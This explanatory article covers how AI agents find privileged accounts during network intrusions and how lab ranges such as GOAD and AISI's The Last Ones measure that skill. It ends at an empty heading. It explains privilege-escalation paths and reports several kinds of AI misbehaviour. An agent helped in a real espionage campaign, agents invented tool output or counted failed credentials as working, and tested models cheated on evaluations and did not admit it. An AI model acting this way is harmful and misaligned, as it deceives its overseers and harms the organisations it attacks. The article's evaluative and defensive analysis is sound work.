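# How AI Agents Identify Privileged Accounts in Cyber Intrusions, and How Such Claims Are Tested

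## Privileged accounts and what it means to identify one

Anthropic reported in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (13 November 2025) that spies had used its coding agent, Claude Code, against about thirty organisations. According to the company, the tasks the agent performed "with minimal human supervision" included identifying the highest-privilege accounts in the systems it had entered.

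A privileged account is a human or machine account whose rights let it control other accounts, systems or data. Intruders want one because they usually start with something much less useful, such as an ordinary employee's password. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop and chooses its next step from the results. A claim that an agent identified privileged accounts can mean anything from reading a list headed "administrators" to working out, from thousands of permissions, which accounts could be used to take over the network.

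### Accounts, groups and permissions

An account is an identity that a computer system recognises. Each account has permissions, which are rules about what its holder may read, change or run. Administrators usually give permissions to groups and then add accounts to those groups, because setting permissions one person at a time is tedious. Some accounts belong to no person. For example, a service account is used by software, such as a backup program that logs in every night to copy files.

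Many organisations manage their accounts, computers and permissions with Microsoft's Active Directory. A payroll clerk's user account, for example, might belong to a payroll group that has permission to open the payroll folder. According to Microsoft's *Active Directory security groups*, a user account can double as a service account, and a group can contain other groups. An account with full control of one Active Directory domain is a domain administrator. Ordinary accounts can't change much, but according to Microsoft's *Appendix B*, a reference guide to privileged accounts, they can read much of the directory by default. So an intruder with the clerk's password can often look up who the administrators are without breaking into anything else.

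Kubernetes, the software that runs many cloud services, works on a cluster of machines and divides it into compartments called namespaces. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes a role as a set of permissions. A binding grants that role to a user, a group or a service account, either in one namespace or across the cluster. For example, a developer on a billing team might have a role that lets her restart programs in the billing namespace, while the billing program has its own service account to read the settings it needs. Roles can only add permissions, because there are no rules that deny them. An identity with full control of the cluster is a cluster administrator.

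Databases also have their own accounts, separate from those of the surrounding network. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, uses one concept, the role, for both users and groups. A role that can log in counts as a database user, according to PostgreSQL's *Role Attributes*. By default, a role inherits the privileges of any role it belongs to. An online shop might log in to its database with a role that can read orders but not staff salaries. A PostgreSQL superuser, by contrast, bypasses all permission checks.

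### Nominal and effective privilege

An account's nominal privilege is what its title or group suggests it can do. Its effective privilege, which can be very different, is everything it can do, including through rights it inherits from groups and rights others have delegated to it.

The three most powerful built-in groups in Active Directory are Enterprise Admins, which covers a whole family of linked domains, Domain Admins, which covers one domain, and Administrators. Their assigned rights differ, but a member of any one group can manipulate the directory to get into the other two, so Microsoft advises treating all three as effectively equivalent. Microsoft's *Implementing Least-Privilege Administrative Models* reports that the Administrators group usually has more members than the other two combined, often because someone believed it was less powerful. The same guide describes servers where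 the local administrators' group contains dozens of nested groups with hundreds of members, almost none of whom appear in a list of the group's direct members.

Group names that sound like job titles are no more reliable as a guide to privilege. Schema Admins sounds powerful, and its members can break the schema that underlies the directory, but they have no administrative rights elsewhere. Backup Operators sounds like a junior role, yet its members can override security restrictions to back up or restore files.

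In a Kubernetes cluster, a role's name can suggest more or less access than the role gives. The built-in role "cluster-admin" gives full control of the cluster if its binding covers the whole cluster, but only of one namespace if its binding covers that namespace. The role "edit" doesn't let its holder view or change roles, but Kubernetes warns that the holder can run programs as any service account in the namespace and so gain that account's access. If one of those accounts controls the whole cluster, every developer with "edit" in that namespace is in effect a cluster administrator, but won't appear in a list of cluster administrators. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists about a dozen rights that can give more access than their names suggest. For example, permission to list stored secrets also reveals their contents.

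The same attribute can give an account more power in an older version of the software than in a newer one. Crunchy Data's *Role Attributes*, a copy of the PostgreSQL 15 manual, warns that a user with the right to create roles can obtain the capabilities of every predefined role, including highly privileged ones. In the version 17 manual, also reproduced by Crunchy Data, such a user has special powers only over roles it has the right to administer, which include the ones it created.

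Privileged accounts are hardest to identify when the privilege depends on access across several systems. MITRE, an American non-profit, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker tactics and techniques. Its entry *Valid Accounts* (2017) notes that permissions overlap between local, domain and cloud accounts, which can let an intruder move from one account to the next until they reach administrator level. An account that appears to have limited permissions in both the directory and the cluster can still be the first link in such a chain, and no single system's list of administrators would show it.

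### Listing, naming, obtaining, confirming, using

"The agent found the admin accounts" can mean five different things. The agent may have listed the accounts, named the privileged ones, obtained a credential (a password, key or token that lets one act as an account), confirmed that the credential works, or used it. Reports often don't distinguish between these, so readers have to work out which of them the agent did.

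ATT&CK helps with this up to a point. It sorts behaviour by tactic (the attacker's goal) and technique (the way of reaching it). MITRE's *Updates* (2026) lists 15 tactics and 227 techniques for company networks in version 20, of October 2026. Four of the tactics matter here. MITRE defines Discovery as trying to figure out the environment, Credential Access as trying to steal account names and passwords, Privilege Escalation as trying to gain higher-level permissions, and Lateral Movement as trying to move through the environment.

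| Step | Place in ATT&CK | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Listing accounts | Discovery: Account Discovery (T1087) | Logs of directory queries, followed by output in the form of an account list |
| Naming the privileged ones | Discovery: Permission Groups Discovery (T1069), or T1087 again | The agent's own list, set against an independent record of who holds which rights |
| Obtaining a credential | Credential Access, for example Unsecured Credentials (T1552) | A log of the file or store that the agent read, and the credential in the agent's output |
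| Confirming that it works | Usually Valid Accounts (T1078) | A successful login in the target system's own log |
| Using it | Valid Accounts (T1078), under Privilege Escalation among other tactics; Lateral Movement if the agent goes on to another system | Logs of what the account then did |

Listing accounts is the easiest to prove. MITRE's *Enumeration of User or Account Information Across Platforms* (2025) describes a pattern for defenders to look for, in which a program queries the account directory and shortly afterwards produces a structured list. According to MITRE's detection guidance, some Windows log events also suggest that someone has extracted a list of groups.

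Naming leaves no such trace in the victim's logs. The judgement that one account matters and another doesn't appears in the model's output, and checking it means comparing the agent's list with ground truth, an independent record of the right answer. MITRE's ATT&CK entry *Permission Groups Discovery* (2020) comes close to describing naming, since it covers reading groups to work out who has elevated permissions. But when MITRE catalogued the campaign that Anthropic had reported, it put both listing accounts and picking out the privileged ones under Account Discovery (T1087). Someone who sees T1087 in an incident report therefore can't tell from the label whether the agent made any judgement about which accounts mattered.

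A credential that an agent obtains may not work. Anthropic found that Claude had sometimes claimed to have obtained credentials that turned out not to work. A password in a configuration file may be years out of date, so an agent that only copies it into its report hasn't established that it works. A successful login shows that the credential is valid, but not how much the account can do.

Once an intruder uses a working credential, the activity can look like ordinary work. MITRE notes that intruders may then use no malware at all, because legitimate access is harder to spot. Behaviour that doesn't fit the account gives them away, such as a service account logging in interactively at a strange hour, or a cluster identity being used from an unexpected machine.

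The five steps can come in a different order. According to Anthropic, the agent in the 2025 campaign also worked backwards, trying the credentials it had collected on one service after another and inferring privilege levels from which services accepted them. This is a fairly direct way to learn effective privilege because it doesn't rely on names or group lists. However, it only covers accounts whose credentials the agent already holds, and every attempt can leave a log entry.

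### What a language model adds

Software did much of this work long before language models. MITRE's *Account Discovery* (2020) entry on domain accounts lists dozens of tools and hacking groups that have collected account lists, including Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges. Another is BloodHound, which maps accounts, groups and the permission paths between them, and can identify domain administrators, according to MITRE. Defenders use the same kind of map. *Scanning for Active Directory Privileges & Privileged Accounts* (Metcalf, 2017) explains how organisations delegate privileged access in Active Directory and how to find out who holds it, as Metcalf's firm did when assessing customers' networks.

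An agent that runs BloodHound and passes on the result adds very little. The same is true of malware that uses a language model to run standard tools. LAMEHUG, which a 2025 analysis by Cato CTRL called the first known malware powered by a language model, appears in MITRE's list because it can collect domain user information with a standard directory-query tool. The use of a model in an attack does not show who or what identified the privileged accounts.

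A language model could add interpretation, the choice of the next step, and recovery from errors. Interpretation matters because much of what makes an account powerful isn't recorded in the directory. A language model can read a handover note which mentions that the old print-server account still runs the nightly software deployment, while mapping software normally reports only the permissions it has collected.

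With a map of permission paths, a person still has to decide which path to follow. Anthropic describes agents as systems that chain tasks together and make decisions with only occasional human input. In one example from its full report, the agent read a table of user accounts, picked out the high-privilege ones and carried on through several further tasks before a human reviewed the findings. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source ones, so anything new was in how the system combined them. It is less clear how much of that to credit to the model, because the attackers had built a scaffold, the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Anthropic says this code tracked the state of the attack and managed the move from one phase to the next.

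Recovery is the least documented of the three. In theory, an agent that hits an error gets it back as text and can try another way, whereas a simple script stops or continues with incomplete results. Anthropic's report describes no such recovery in detail, and the credentials that didn't work suggest the opposite, since an agent that mistakes a failure for a success has no reason to try again. A fair way to measure the model's contribution would be to run the mapping software alone on the same network and see how much the agent adds to its results.

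### Scoring an answer

The usual measures for that comparison are precision and recall. Precision is the share of the accounts an agent names that are privileged, and recall is the share of all privileged accounts that the agent names.

Say a network has 500 accounts, of which 12 are effectively privileged. Four of the 12 belong to the administrators' group, and the other eight are privileged only through inherited or delegated rights. An agent studies the network and names 15 accounts, nine of them correctly. Its precision is 9/15, or 60%, and its recall is 9/12, or 75%. Another agent only reads the administrators' group and names the four accounts in it. Its precision is 100%, but its recall is 4/12, or 33%.

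Every account the group reader named was privileged, but reporting only that would leave out that it missed all eight of the accounts that were hard to find. The agent with the untidy list must have found at least five of those eight, because at most four of its nine correct answers can have come from the group.

Plain accuracy, the share of all 500 accounts that an agent sorts correctly, would not show the difference. The first agent wrongly names six accounts and misses three, so it scores 98.2%. The group reader makes eight mistakes and scores slightly higher, at 98.4%. An agent that names no accounts still scores 97.6%.

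Whether precision or recall matters more depends on how the agent is used. An intruder may need only one privileged account, so low recall can be good enough, and wrong names waste some time and perhaps cause a few failed logins that a defender might notice. A successful takeover is therefore weak evidence of skill at identification, because the agent may have found the one obvious administrator and missed the rest. A defender who uses an agent to find dangerous accounts before an attacker does needs high recall, because a single missed account can be enough for the attacker.

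Recall is also harder to measure than precision. In the example, measuring precision means checking 15 accounts, while measuring recall requires knowing the effective privilege of all 500. The person who built a laboratory network can know this because they put the 12 accounts there. On a company's live network, quite possibly nobody does. Anthropic published neither the number of accounts the agent named in the 2025 campaign nor the number it got right, so outsiders can't calculate even the precision.

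## Laboratory tests on simulated company directories

Game of Active Directory (GOAD) is a practice network that imitates a company running on Active Directory. The security firm Orange Cyberdefense maintains it, and people train on it to learn penetration testing (attacking a network, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses). Researchers also use it to test AI agents, because anyone can rebuild it and its makers publish much of its contents.

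### The testbed and its answer key

*Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (Happe and Cito, 2025) describes GOAD as having five Windows servers and three domains. Three of the servers each control one domain, and the other two run websites and databases. The users are named after *Game of Thrones* characters. Scripts generate network activity on their behalf every few minutes, because some attacks only work while somebody is using the network. The planted weaknesses include reused passwords, login details left in shared files, and ordinary accounts with the right to change powerful groups.

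The project's documentation lists the computers, users, service accounts and many of the weaknesses, with diagrams of routes an attacker could take, so researchers can check an agent's findings against it. If an agent reports that a service account can take over a domain, the only way to check on a live network may be to try it, which is risky. In GOAD, a researcher can look up the account's rights, or try the takeover and rebuild the lab afterwards.

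The key is incomplete, though, because GOAD's developers keep adding weaknesses and the diagrams don't show every route. Happe and Cito decided that the diagrams were unsuitable as a baseline. The gaps make the key more useful for measuring precision than recall. Installation scripts create the accounts and permissions, so a complete record should be possible in principle, but somebody would have to work out every account's effective privilege from those scripts.

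### Happe and Cito's 2025 experiment

Happe and Cito, of TU Wien in Vienna, built an agent called Cochise and tested it in an assumed breach, an exercise that starts with the attacker already inside the network. Testers in such exercises usually aim to become domain administrator. Cochise started with control of a Linux machine on GOAD's internal network and a list of possible usernames, but no passwords for them.

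The scaffold divides the work between two language models. The planner keeps a tree-structured to-do list and chooses the next task. The executor turns that task into commands, runs them on the Linux machine, reads the results and tries again, for up to ten rounds. It then sends a summary to the planner and starts the next task with an empty history. Anything needed for later tasks, such as a valid username, therefore has to go into the planner's list.

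In the first version of the study, Happe and Cito used OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), as the planner and GPT-4o as the executor. They made six runs of about two hours each, stopping because two runs in a row had produced no new accounts and no new leads (weaknesses the agent had noticed but not yet exploited).

The six runs compromised three, two, three, one, one and one accounts, an average of 1.8, but only five different accounts in total. An account counted as compromised only if the agent had extracted its password or had successfully used a stolen login token or password hash. Professional penetration testers counted the accounts from the logs, and outsiders can repeat the count because Happe and Cito published the logs.

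On average, each run also ended with 6.5 leads that the agent hadn't followed up. The agent found three files in shared folders that might contain login details. One was a script containing a password, which the agent recognised every time it read the file. Another was a message between two characters that mentioned the name of a sword. The agent recognised the characters but didn't connect them to their accounts or try the sword's name as a password. The third contained an encrypted password, and the agent wrote two small programs to decrypt it, but neither worked.

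Conventional scanners don't read files like these and then use what they find, so even the partial successes are evidence that a language model might add a layer of interpretation. The agent also noticed the *Game of Thrones* theme and proposed passwords to match it.

About 36% of the agent's commands were invalid. The failure rate was 94% with one password-cracking program, because the agent kept giving it malformed data. A run cost $23.16 on average, nearly all of it for the planner, and Happe and Cito put the average cost per compromised account at $17.47. They compare this with the $100 to $300 an hour that penetration-testing firms typically charge. But the six runs kept finding the same accounts. Together they cost about $139 and compromised five different accounts, or about $28 per account.

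The scores measure how many accounts the agent took, so a domain administrator counts the same as an intern. Some evidence suggests that the agent also looked for the important accounts. Human testers labelled its tasks with ATT&CK techniques and classed 19 tasks, across five of the six runs, as looking up permission groups, and nine, across four runs, as account discovery. Guessing and cracking passwords accounted for 62 tasks. The agent rarely used the mapping software BloodHound. Nobody scored what it concluded from the groups it looked up, so the experiment didn't measure how well it identified privileged accounts.

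The peer-reviewed version of *Can LLMs Hack Enterprise Networks?* (2025) extended the comparison to five model set-ups. The limitations it lists include agents pursuing hopeless approaches for too long and information getting lost between planner and executor. The authors thought safety problems still made human supervision necessary.

Happe and Cito (2026) followed with a replication report in March 2026. It lists six runs each for GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3, and o1 paired with GPT-4o. They chose six because no set-up had needed more runs before new accounts and leads stopped appearing. In a netidee blog post, *LLM Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), Happe wrote that reasoning models "dramatically outperformed" standard ones.

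The replication report comes from the original authors and explains how to rebuild the lab and rerun the analysis on the published logs. For the pairing of o1 and GPT-4o, its log analysis gives an average cost of $23.28 per run, which nearly matches the $23.16 in the first version. The report doesn't test whether another team would get the same results from fresh runs, so the word "replication" could mislead.

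### Newer models on the same network

All five of these set-ups are now out of date. In *Cochise* (2026), Happe and Cito ran a newer version of their agent on GOAD, five times with Gemini 3 Flash and five times with Claude Opus 4.7. The agent took over at least one of the three domains in every run, and all three in three of the five runs with each model.

| Set-up | Runs | Accounts per hour | Cost per hour | Cost per account |
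|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 and GPT-4o (2025) | 6 | just under 1 | about $12 | $17.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (2026) | 5 | 15.8 | $1.75 | $0.11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 5 | 37.8 | $21.35 | $0.74 |

The hourly figures for 2025 come from dividing the average accounts and cost per run by the average length of a run. The jump is very large, but measuring accounts per hour exaggerates it. An attacker who controls a domain can usually extract the credentials of every account in it. Happe and Cito show one run in which the agent gained administrator access to a domain controller and then did this. A single success can therefore add many accounts, including many that the agent never had to identify.

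Taking over a domain is the better measure for our purposes because it requires an account or machine identity that controls the domain, although it doesn't require finding all of them. Five runs are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an agent succeeds in three of five independent attempts, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

The scaffold also changed, with the newer version adding a separate store for findings and compromised accounts. Happe and Cito still credit the offensive capability to the models rather than to their code, and call the improvement since their original work "especially concerning". They conclude that GOAD leaves little room to measure further progress.

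### NeuroSploit and its prewritten instructions

*Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (dos Santos, 2026) reports the highest scores on GOAD. Dos Santos, an independent researcher, tested his own tool, NeuroSploit, with nine models, including GPT-6 Astra and three versions of Claude Opus. Unlike Cochise, NeuroSploit started with an ordinary employee's username and password.

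His main measure, coverage, is the share of 14 categories of attack technique that the agent carried out with program output as proof. All nine scores with NeuroSploit were either 96.4% or 100%. A score of 96.4% is 13.5 out of 14, so a technique that the agent tried but didn't finish apparently earned half a point. He also measured how long each model took to gain control of all three domains. GPT-6 Astra was fastest at 118 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6 was slowest at 182.

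NeuroSploit contains 473 instruction files, including 22 on individual Active Directory techniques and seven on sequences of them. Each file sets out the stages of an attack, the decisions to make and the commands to expect. Dos Santos also tested the three Opus models without NeuroSploit, giving them the same attack programs, the login details, a description of the network and a short general instruction. Their coverage fell to between 21% and 54%.

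The gap is large, but it can't all be attributed to the prewritten instructions. NeuroSploit also has a second model check each finding, requires proof that a password works, and abandons approaches that fail. The study doesn't remove these features one at a time, so it compares the whole package with a bare model that has to work out on its own which of the 14 categories to try.

Two of the categories come close to identifying privileged accounts: mapping the directory, and using permissions that one account holds over another. Without NeuroSploit, all three Opus models mapped the directory, but only Opus 4.8 succeeded in using such permissions. Opus 4.7 tried without finishing, and Opus 4.6 didn't try. In one of the runs with NeuroSploit, the directory map showed that a service account had full control of the Domain Admins group. The account wasn't a member but could add itself, which is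 an example of effective privilege. BloodHound produced that map. The agent only acted on it, and had an instruction file for that exact sequence of steps.

In 39 cases, an unassisted model invented or embellished a program's output. In 35, it read an error message as a success, and in 30, it declared a credential valid because of its format, without trying to log in. Anthropic's report of credentials that didn't work describes the same sort of problem in a real campaign.

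The study's own checking is limited. Precision rests on "expert review", but dos Santos doesn't name the experts or say how many there were or whether they were independent of him. The number of runs is also unclear. The protocol specifies three runs per condition, but the analysis of failures counts 27 unassisted runs, nine per model. That analysis finds 104 false claims, which average about four per run over 27 runs or about twelve over nine. Neither average matches the seven to nine false claims per run reported elsewhere in the study.

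Dos Santos writes that NeuroSploit, with Opus 4.8, found 31 of 31 planted weaknesses. This claim is the most relevant to recall, but it is also the weakest. NeuroSploit reported 31 findings in total, and the study itemises only 22 of them, describing the rest as further instances of the same techniques. The study doesn't show that anyone set the total of planted weaknesses beforehand from GOAD's documentation, and if the total came from NeuroSploit's own findings, a perfect score was guaranteed.

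### How much the scaffold contributes

Dos Santos concludes from these results that the code around the model matters more than the model. Happe and Cito's newer runs make that hard to accept as a general rule. The core of Cochise is 630 lines of code, far too little to hold a library of instructions like NeuroSploit's, yet with Claude Opus 4.7 it took over all three domains in three of five runs. In the NeuroSploit study, the same model without NeuroSploit had not taken over all three after eight hours. The conditions differed in several ways, but the comparison suggests that the bare model in that study was an unusually weak baseline.

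Some scaffolding does seem to help. Happe and Cito also tried mini-SWE-agent, a minimal agent for programming tasks with no means of managing a long plan. It broke into GOAD but did not get past the first stages. They present this as an observation about one model with one scaffold at one time, and expect models to need less scaffolding as they improve.

Incalmo, a system from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, lets a model choose a general action, such as scanning the network, and uses specialised components to turn it into detailed commands. Campus Technology's *Research* (2025) reports that models using Incalmo achieved at least partial success in nine of ten simulated networks and completed the whole attack in five. With Incalmo, the small models Claude Haiku 3.5 and Gemini 2 Flash succeeded fully in five networks, while larger models without it failed entirely. One of the team's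 networks imitated the one that attackers breached at the credit agency Equifax in 2017, according to HSToday's *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Show How AI Can Autonomously Hack Enterprise Networks*.

Incalmo's scores count stages of an attack, such as copying data out of databases, so like the GOAD scores, they don't measure the identification of accounts separately. They also show that a score can mislead when the scaffold isn't described. A model that fails completely when it has to write every command itself may still be able to choose a sensible next step. A good result with Incalmo is partly due to the components people wrote for it.

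In his blog post, Happe leaves open whether such layers will last. He notes that programmers are moving towards general agents that simply run commands, and that penetration testing may or may not follow. Treating 2025 results for small models as a rule for 2026 ones would overstate the evidence.

### From GOAD to a company's network

GOAD and walkthroughs for defeating it are public, so a model trained on them might reproduce the answers from its training data. Happe and Cito searched their 2025 logs for signs of this, such as an agent using one of GOAD's well-known passwords before finding any trace of that password, and found none.

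This is good evidence against the crudest kind of memorisation, but weaker evidence against a subtler kind, in which a model has learned from walkthroughs which weaknesses to look for first and then goes through all the proper steps to find them. The result also applies only to the models they tested. Happe and Cito report no such search in their 2026 paper for the newer models, which may have been trained on more walkthroughs, and perhaps even on the logs the two researchers published in 2025. Changing the names, passwords and permission paths in GOAD before a test would help settle this, because a model that relied on memory should then do worse.

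The test networks are also deliberately weak. Happe and Cito compare GOAD to the badly maintained network of a small or medium-sized company, and defend it as a standard training environment with realistic complications, such as accounts that lock after too many wrong passwords. The results are therefore relevant to companies like that. But GOAD offers several routes to the same domain, so an agent can miss most of them and still succeed. A better-maintained network might have only one route, through a forgotten service account. Dos Santos accepts that NeuroSploit's coverage would almost certainly be lower on a well-monitored network, and he lists tests on other layouts as future work.

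An agent that identifies privileged accounts with high precision in a small lab can still produce a very poor list in a large company. NeuroSploit's directory map of one GOAD domain contained 23 users. If five of them were privileged, and an agent found all five but also wrongly flagged 2% of the ordinary accounts, it would usually make no false claims. In a company with 10,000 accounts, of which 50 are privileged, an agent that found all 50 with the same error rate would make 199 false claims, and only one in five of the accounts it named would be privileged.

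Finally, GOAD is only lightly defended. It runs Microsoft's Defender antivirus software, according to Happe's post, but no security team investigates alerts or disables stolen accounts. Happe and Cito partly allowed for this by telling the agent not to try long lists of passwords against live accounts, which a real intruder would avoid. In the NeuroSploit study, Opus 4.8 without the tool made four attempts at password guessing that would have locked accounts on a working network. Lockouts have little effect on the agent in a lab, but in a company they might prompt a call to the help desk and end the intrusion.

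Lab tests can also understate what an agent could do. The 2025 runs stopped after about two hours with leads still open, whereas a real intruder may have weeks. For future tests, Happe and Cito suggest networks with fewer weaknesses, several layers to get through, and active defenders.

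## Multi-step attack ranges run by institutes and AI developers

A cyber range is a simulated network for attack and defence exercises. Government institutes and AI developers use ranges to measure how far an agent gets in one long attack. Unlike GOAD, which offers several routes to the same domain, these ranges have a longer path through several parts of a network, and an agent that can't complete one step may never reach later steps.

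### How AISI scores a long attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a range called "The Last Ones". It simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has four subnets, or separate sections, and about 20 computers, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026). The agent starts with access to the network, as in the assumed-breach tests on GOAD, so the range doesn't test breaking in from outside.

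AISI gives credit for each step, so a run that completes 16 steps scores 50% even though the attack as a whole failed. The steps belong to nine larger milestones, including credential theft and lateral movement (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*). The agent doesn't see its score and learns only whether it has finished the whole task, so it has to recognise for itself when it has found a useful password.

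Each attempt ends when the agent has used 100 million tokens, the chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. The count includes everything the model reads, so an agent that rereads its history at every turn reaches the limit quickly. When the history gets too long, the model replaces the older part with a summary. If the model leaves an account name out of the summary, the name is lost unless the agent finds it again. Some tests limit time instead. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results on one benchmark with limits of two and six hours.

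AISI usually makes ten attempts with each model, because the same model can get much further in one run than in the next.

The range involves privilege at several points, most clearly when the attacker steals credentials. Moving to another computer usually requires an account with rights on that computer, and taking over the whole network requires control of whatever governs it. AISI's posts don't list the accounts in the network or the rights each step requires, so readers can't tell how many of the 32 steps involve privilege.

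### How far the models got

In the April tests, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, averaged 22 steps and finished three of its ten attempts, which made it the first model to complete the range.

The average of 22 steps is a little misleading because three finished runs account for 96 steps, which leaves about 124 for the other seven, or just under 18 each. In those seven, Mythos Preview therefore got only slightly further than Opus 4.6 did on average. Most of its lead came from the three runs it finished.

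In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten.

Two more results followed in July. AISI tested an early version of Claude Opus 5, which finished eight of ten attempts, according to findings that Anthropic quotes in the model's system card. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model finished one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models reached 28.5.

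| Model | Results published | Attempts finished | 95% interval for the finishing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| Claude Opus 5, early version | July 2026 | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |

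Weaker models stop much earlier. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) when AISI tested it, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI cautions that such a curve can't show whether the model lacked the technical skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

To check whether models were still improving as they used more tokens, McFadyen and colleagues compared each model's score at 100 million tokens with its score at 50 million. They called remaining growth weak if it was below one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens, meaning the last doubling added less than about a tenth of a step. Three of the five models examined on The Last Ones were still improving faster than that. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had levelled off, probably because it couldn't get any further, and the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview had levelled off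 near the maximum score. For the three models still improving, the published averages show how far they get within this token budget, but a patient attacker could use more tokens.

### What ten attempts can show

The table uses Wilson intervals, a standard way to estimate the range of true success rates consistent with a small number of attempts. Three finishes in ten attempts are consistent with a true rate of about 11% to 60%, and six in ten with about 31% to 83%.

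These two intervals overlap a good deal, so the results are weak evidence that the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview is better at this range. Two results can differ reliably even when their intervals overlap slightly, but a direct comparison also shows only weak evidence of a difference here. The two checkpoints finished the range in nine of their 20 combined attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would divide those nine finishes at least this unevenly about 37% of the time.

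The newer checkpoint also finished a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts, which AISI says no model had done before. The newer checkpoint is probably stronger, but the evidence does not establish that its success rate doubled between April and May.

The same problem affects the April comparison of Mythos Preview with Opus 4.6. If the two models were equally likely to finish, one of them would have all three finishes about 21% of the time. The average number of steps uses more of the data because every run contributes to it, but AISI's posts give only the average and the lowest and highest runs, which isn't enough to calculate an interval for the average.

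Chance is a poor explanation for some of the differences. Opus 5 finished eight attempts and Kimi K3 finished one, and two equally good models would differ that much by chance less than 1% of the time. Kimi K3's single finish shows that it can complete the range, but gives little evidence of how often it does. When McFadyen and colleagues analysed other benchmarks, they counted a task as solvable by a model only if the model had solved it at least twice, to rule out lucky successes.

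Reliably telling a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take roughly 42 attempts with each model, under the usual statistical conventions. AISI says a full run costs about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so 42 runs of Opus 4.6 would cost about $3,600. Money therefore doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to running more attempts, at least for models at that price. But more attempts on The Last Ones would improve the estimate only for that network. A model that nearly always finds the right account there could still fail in a network with a different layout.

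### Reading privilege steps from the score

An ordinary employee's rights aren't enough to take over a network, so an agent that finishes The Last Ones by the route its designers intended must have gained and used more privileged access along the way. This is good evidence that, for at least some accounts or systems, the agent completed the later stages of the work, which are obtaining access, confirming that it works and using it.

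Success on the range is weaker evidence that the agent can pick out the accounts that matter. AISI's description of the planted weaknesses, which Anthropic reproduces, includes outdated software and configuration errors as well as reused credentials. An agent can gain control of a computer through outdated software without working out who its administrators are. The range also contains an intentional path. If the only password an agent finds on one computer opens the next, the agent can move forward by trying it, without comparing that account with any others. As with any takeover, an agent can get a perfect score even if its recall, the share of important accounts it identifies, is very low.

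A model also has to finish the range without cheating. AISI has warned that a model may appear to show a capability when it has instead exploited the task or the test environment, and every model it tested for this tried to cheat. The models didn't reliably admit it when asked, so evaluators have to check the logs of finished runs. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began in an OpenAI evaluation and shows that agents can act far outside a test.

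Unfinished runs are harder to interpret, because an agent can fail before it reaches the skill being tested. AISI designed Cooling Tower to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office systems that came first. AISI therefore declined to conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. The same caution should apply to claims about identifying privileged accounts. If step 12 of an attack requires decrypting a file and step 14 requires choosing the right service account, a run that stops at step 11 provides no evidence about the agent's ability to choose accounts.

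A better measure of skill at identifying privileged accounts would be the success rate among runs that reach a privilege step. If four of ten runs reach step 14 and three of those four choose the right account, the overall rate is 30%, but the rate among runs that reached the step is 75%. With only four runs, the 95% interval for that second rate is about 30% to 95%. Readers can't calculate this rate for The Last Ones because the charts in AISI's posts mark named milestones but plot average progress.

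The average can even rank an agent above one that is better at finding privileged accounts. An agent that is excellent at judging accounts might stall at step 11 because it can't decrypt a file, while a worse judge of accounts might reach step 20 by exploiting outdated software on every computer it encounters.

### Ranges without defenders

Like GOAD, The Last Ones has no security team to respond to an attack. AISI writes that the range also lacks defensive tools and doesn't penalize the agent for actions that would set off alerts. On this evidence, AISI says Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it has access, but AISI can't say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

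A newer range, "Doing Life", resembles The Last Ones but adds some basic protection. Every computer has antivirus software, old communication protocols are switched off, and network traffic needs a cryptographic signature, so an attacker can't alter it in transit. No model AISI had tested by July 2026 had finished this range. Opus 5 got the furthest, reaching step 22 of 23, while the best attempts by Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview reached step 21. But Opus 5 was less consistent in the later stages and completed fewer steps on average than either Mythos model.

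Basic protection therefore stopped all of these models from finishing, but it didn't keep them out of most of the network. Even with this protection, nobody acted on the detections the system recorded. In a company whose security team responds to alarms, an attack that set one off at step 5 might never reach step 22.

In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) also argue that assessments now probably need active defenders who can detect and counter an attack. They add that these tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on how good the defenders are. An agent that takes over a privileged account against a weak team may fail against a better one, so evaluators would have to describe the defenders as carefully as the model.

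### Range tests in system cards

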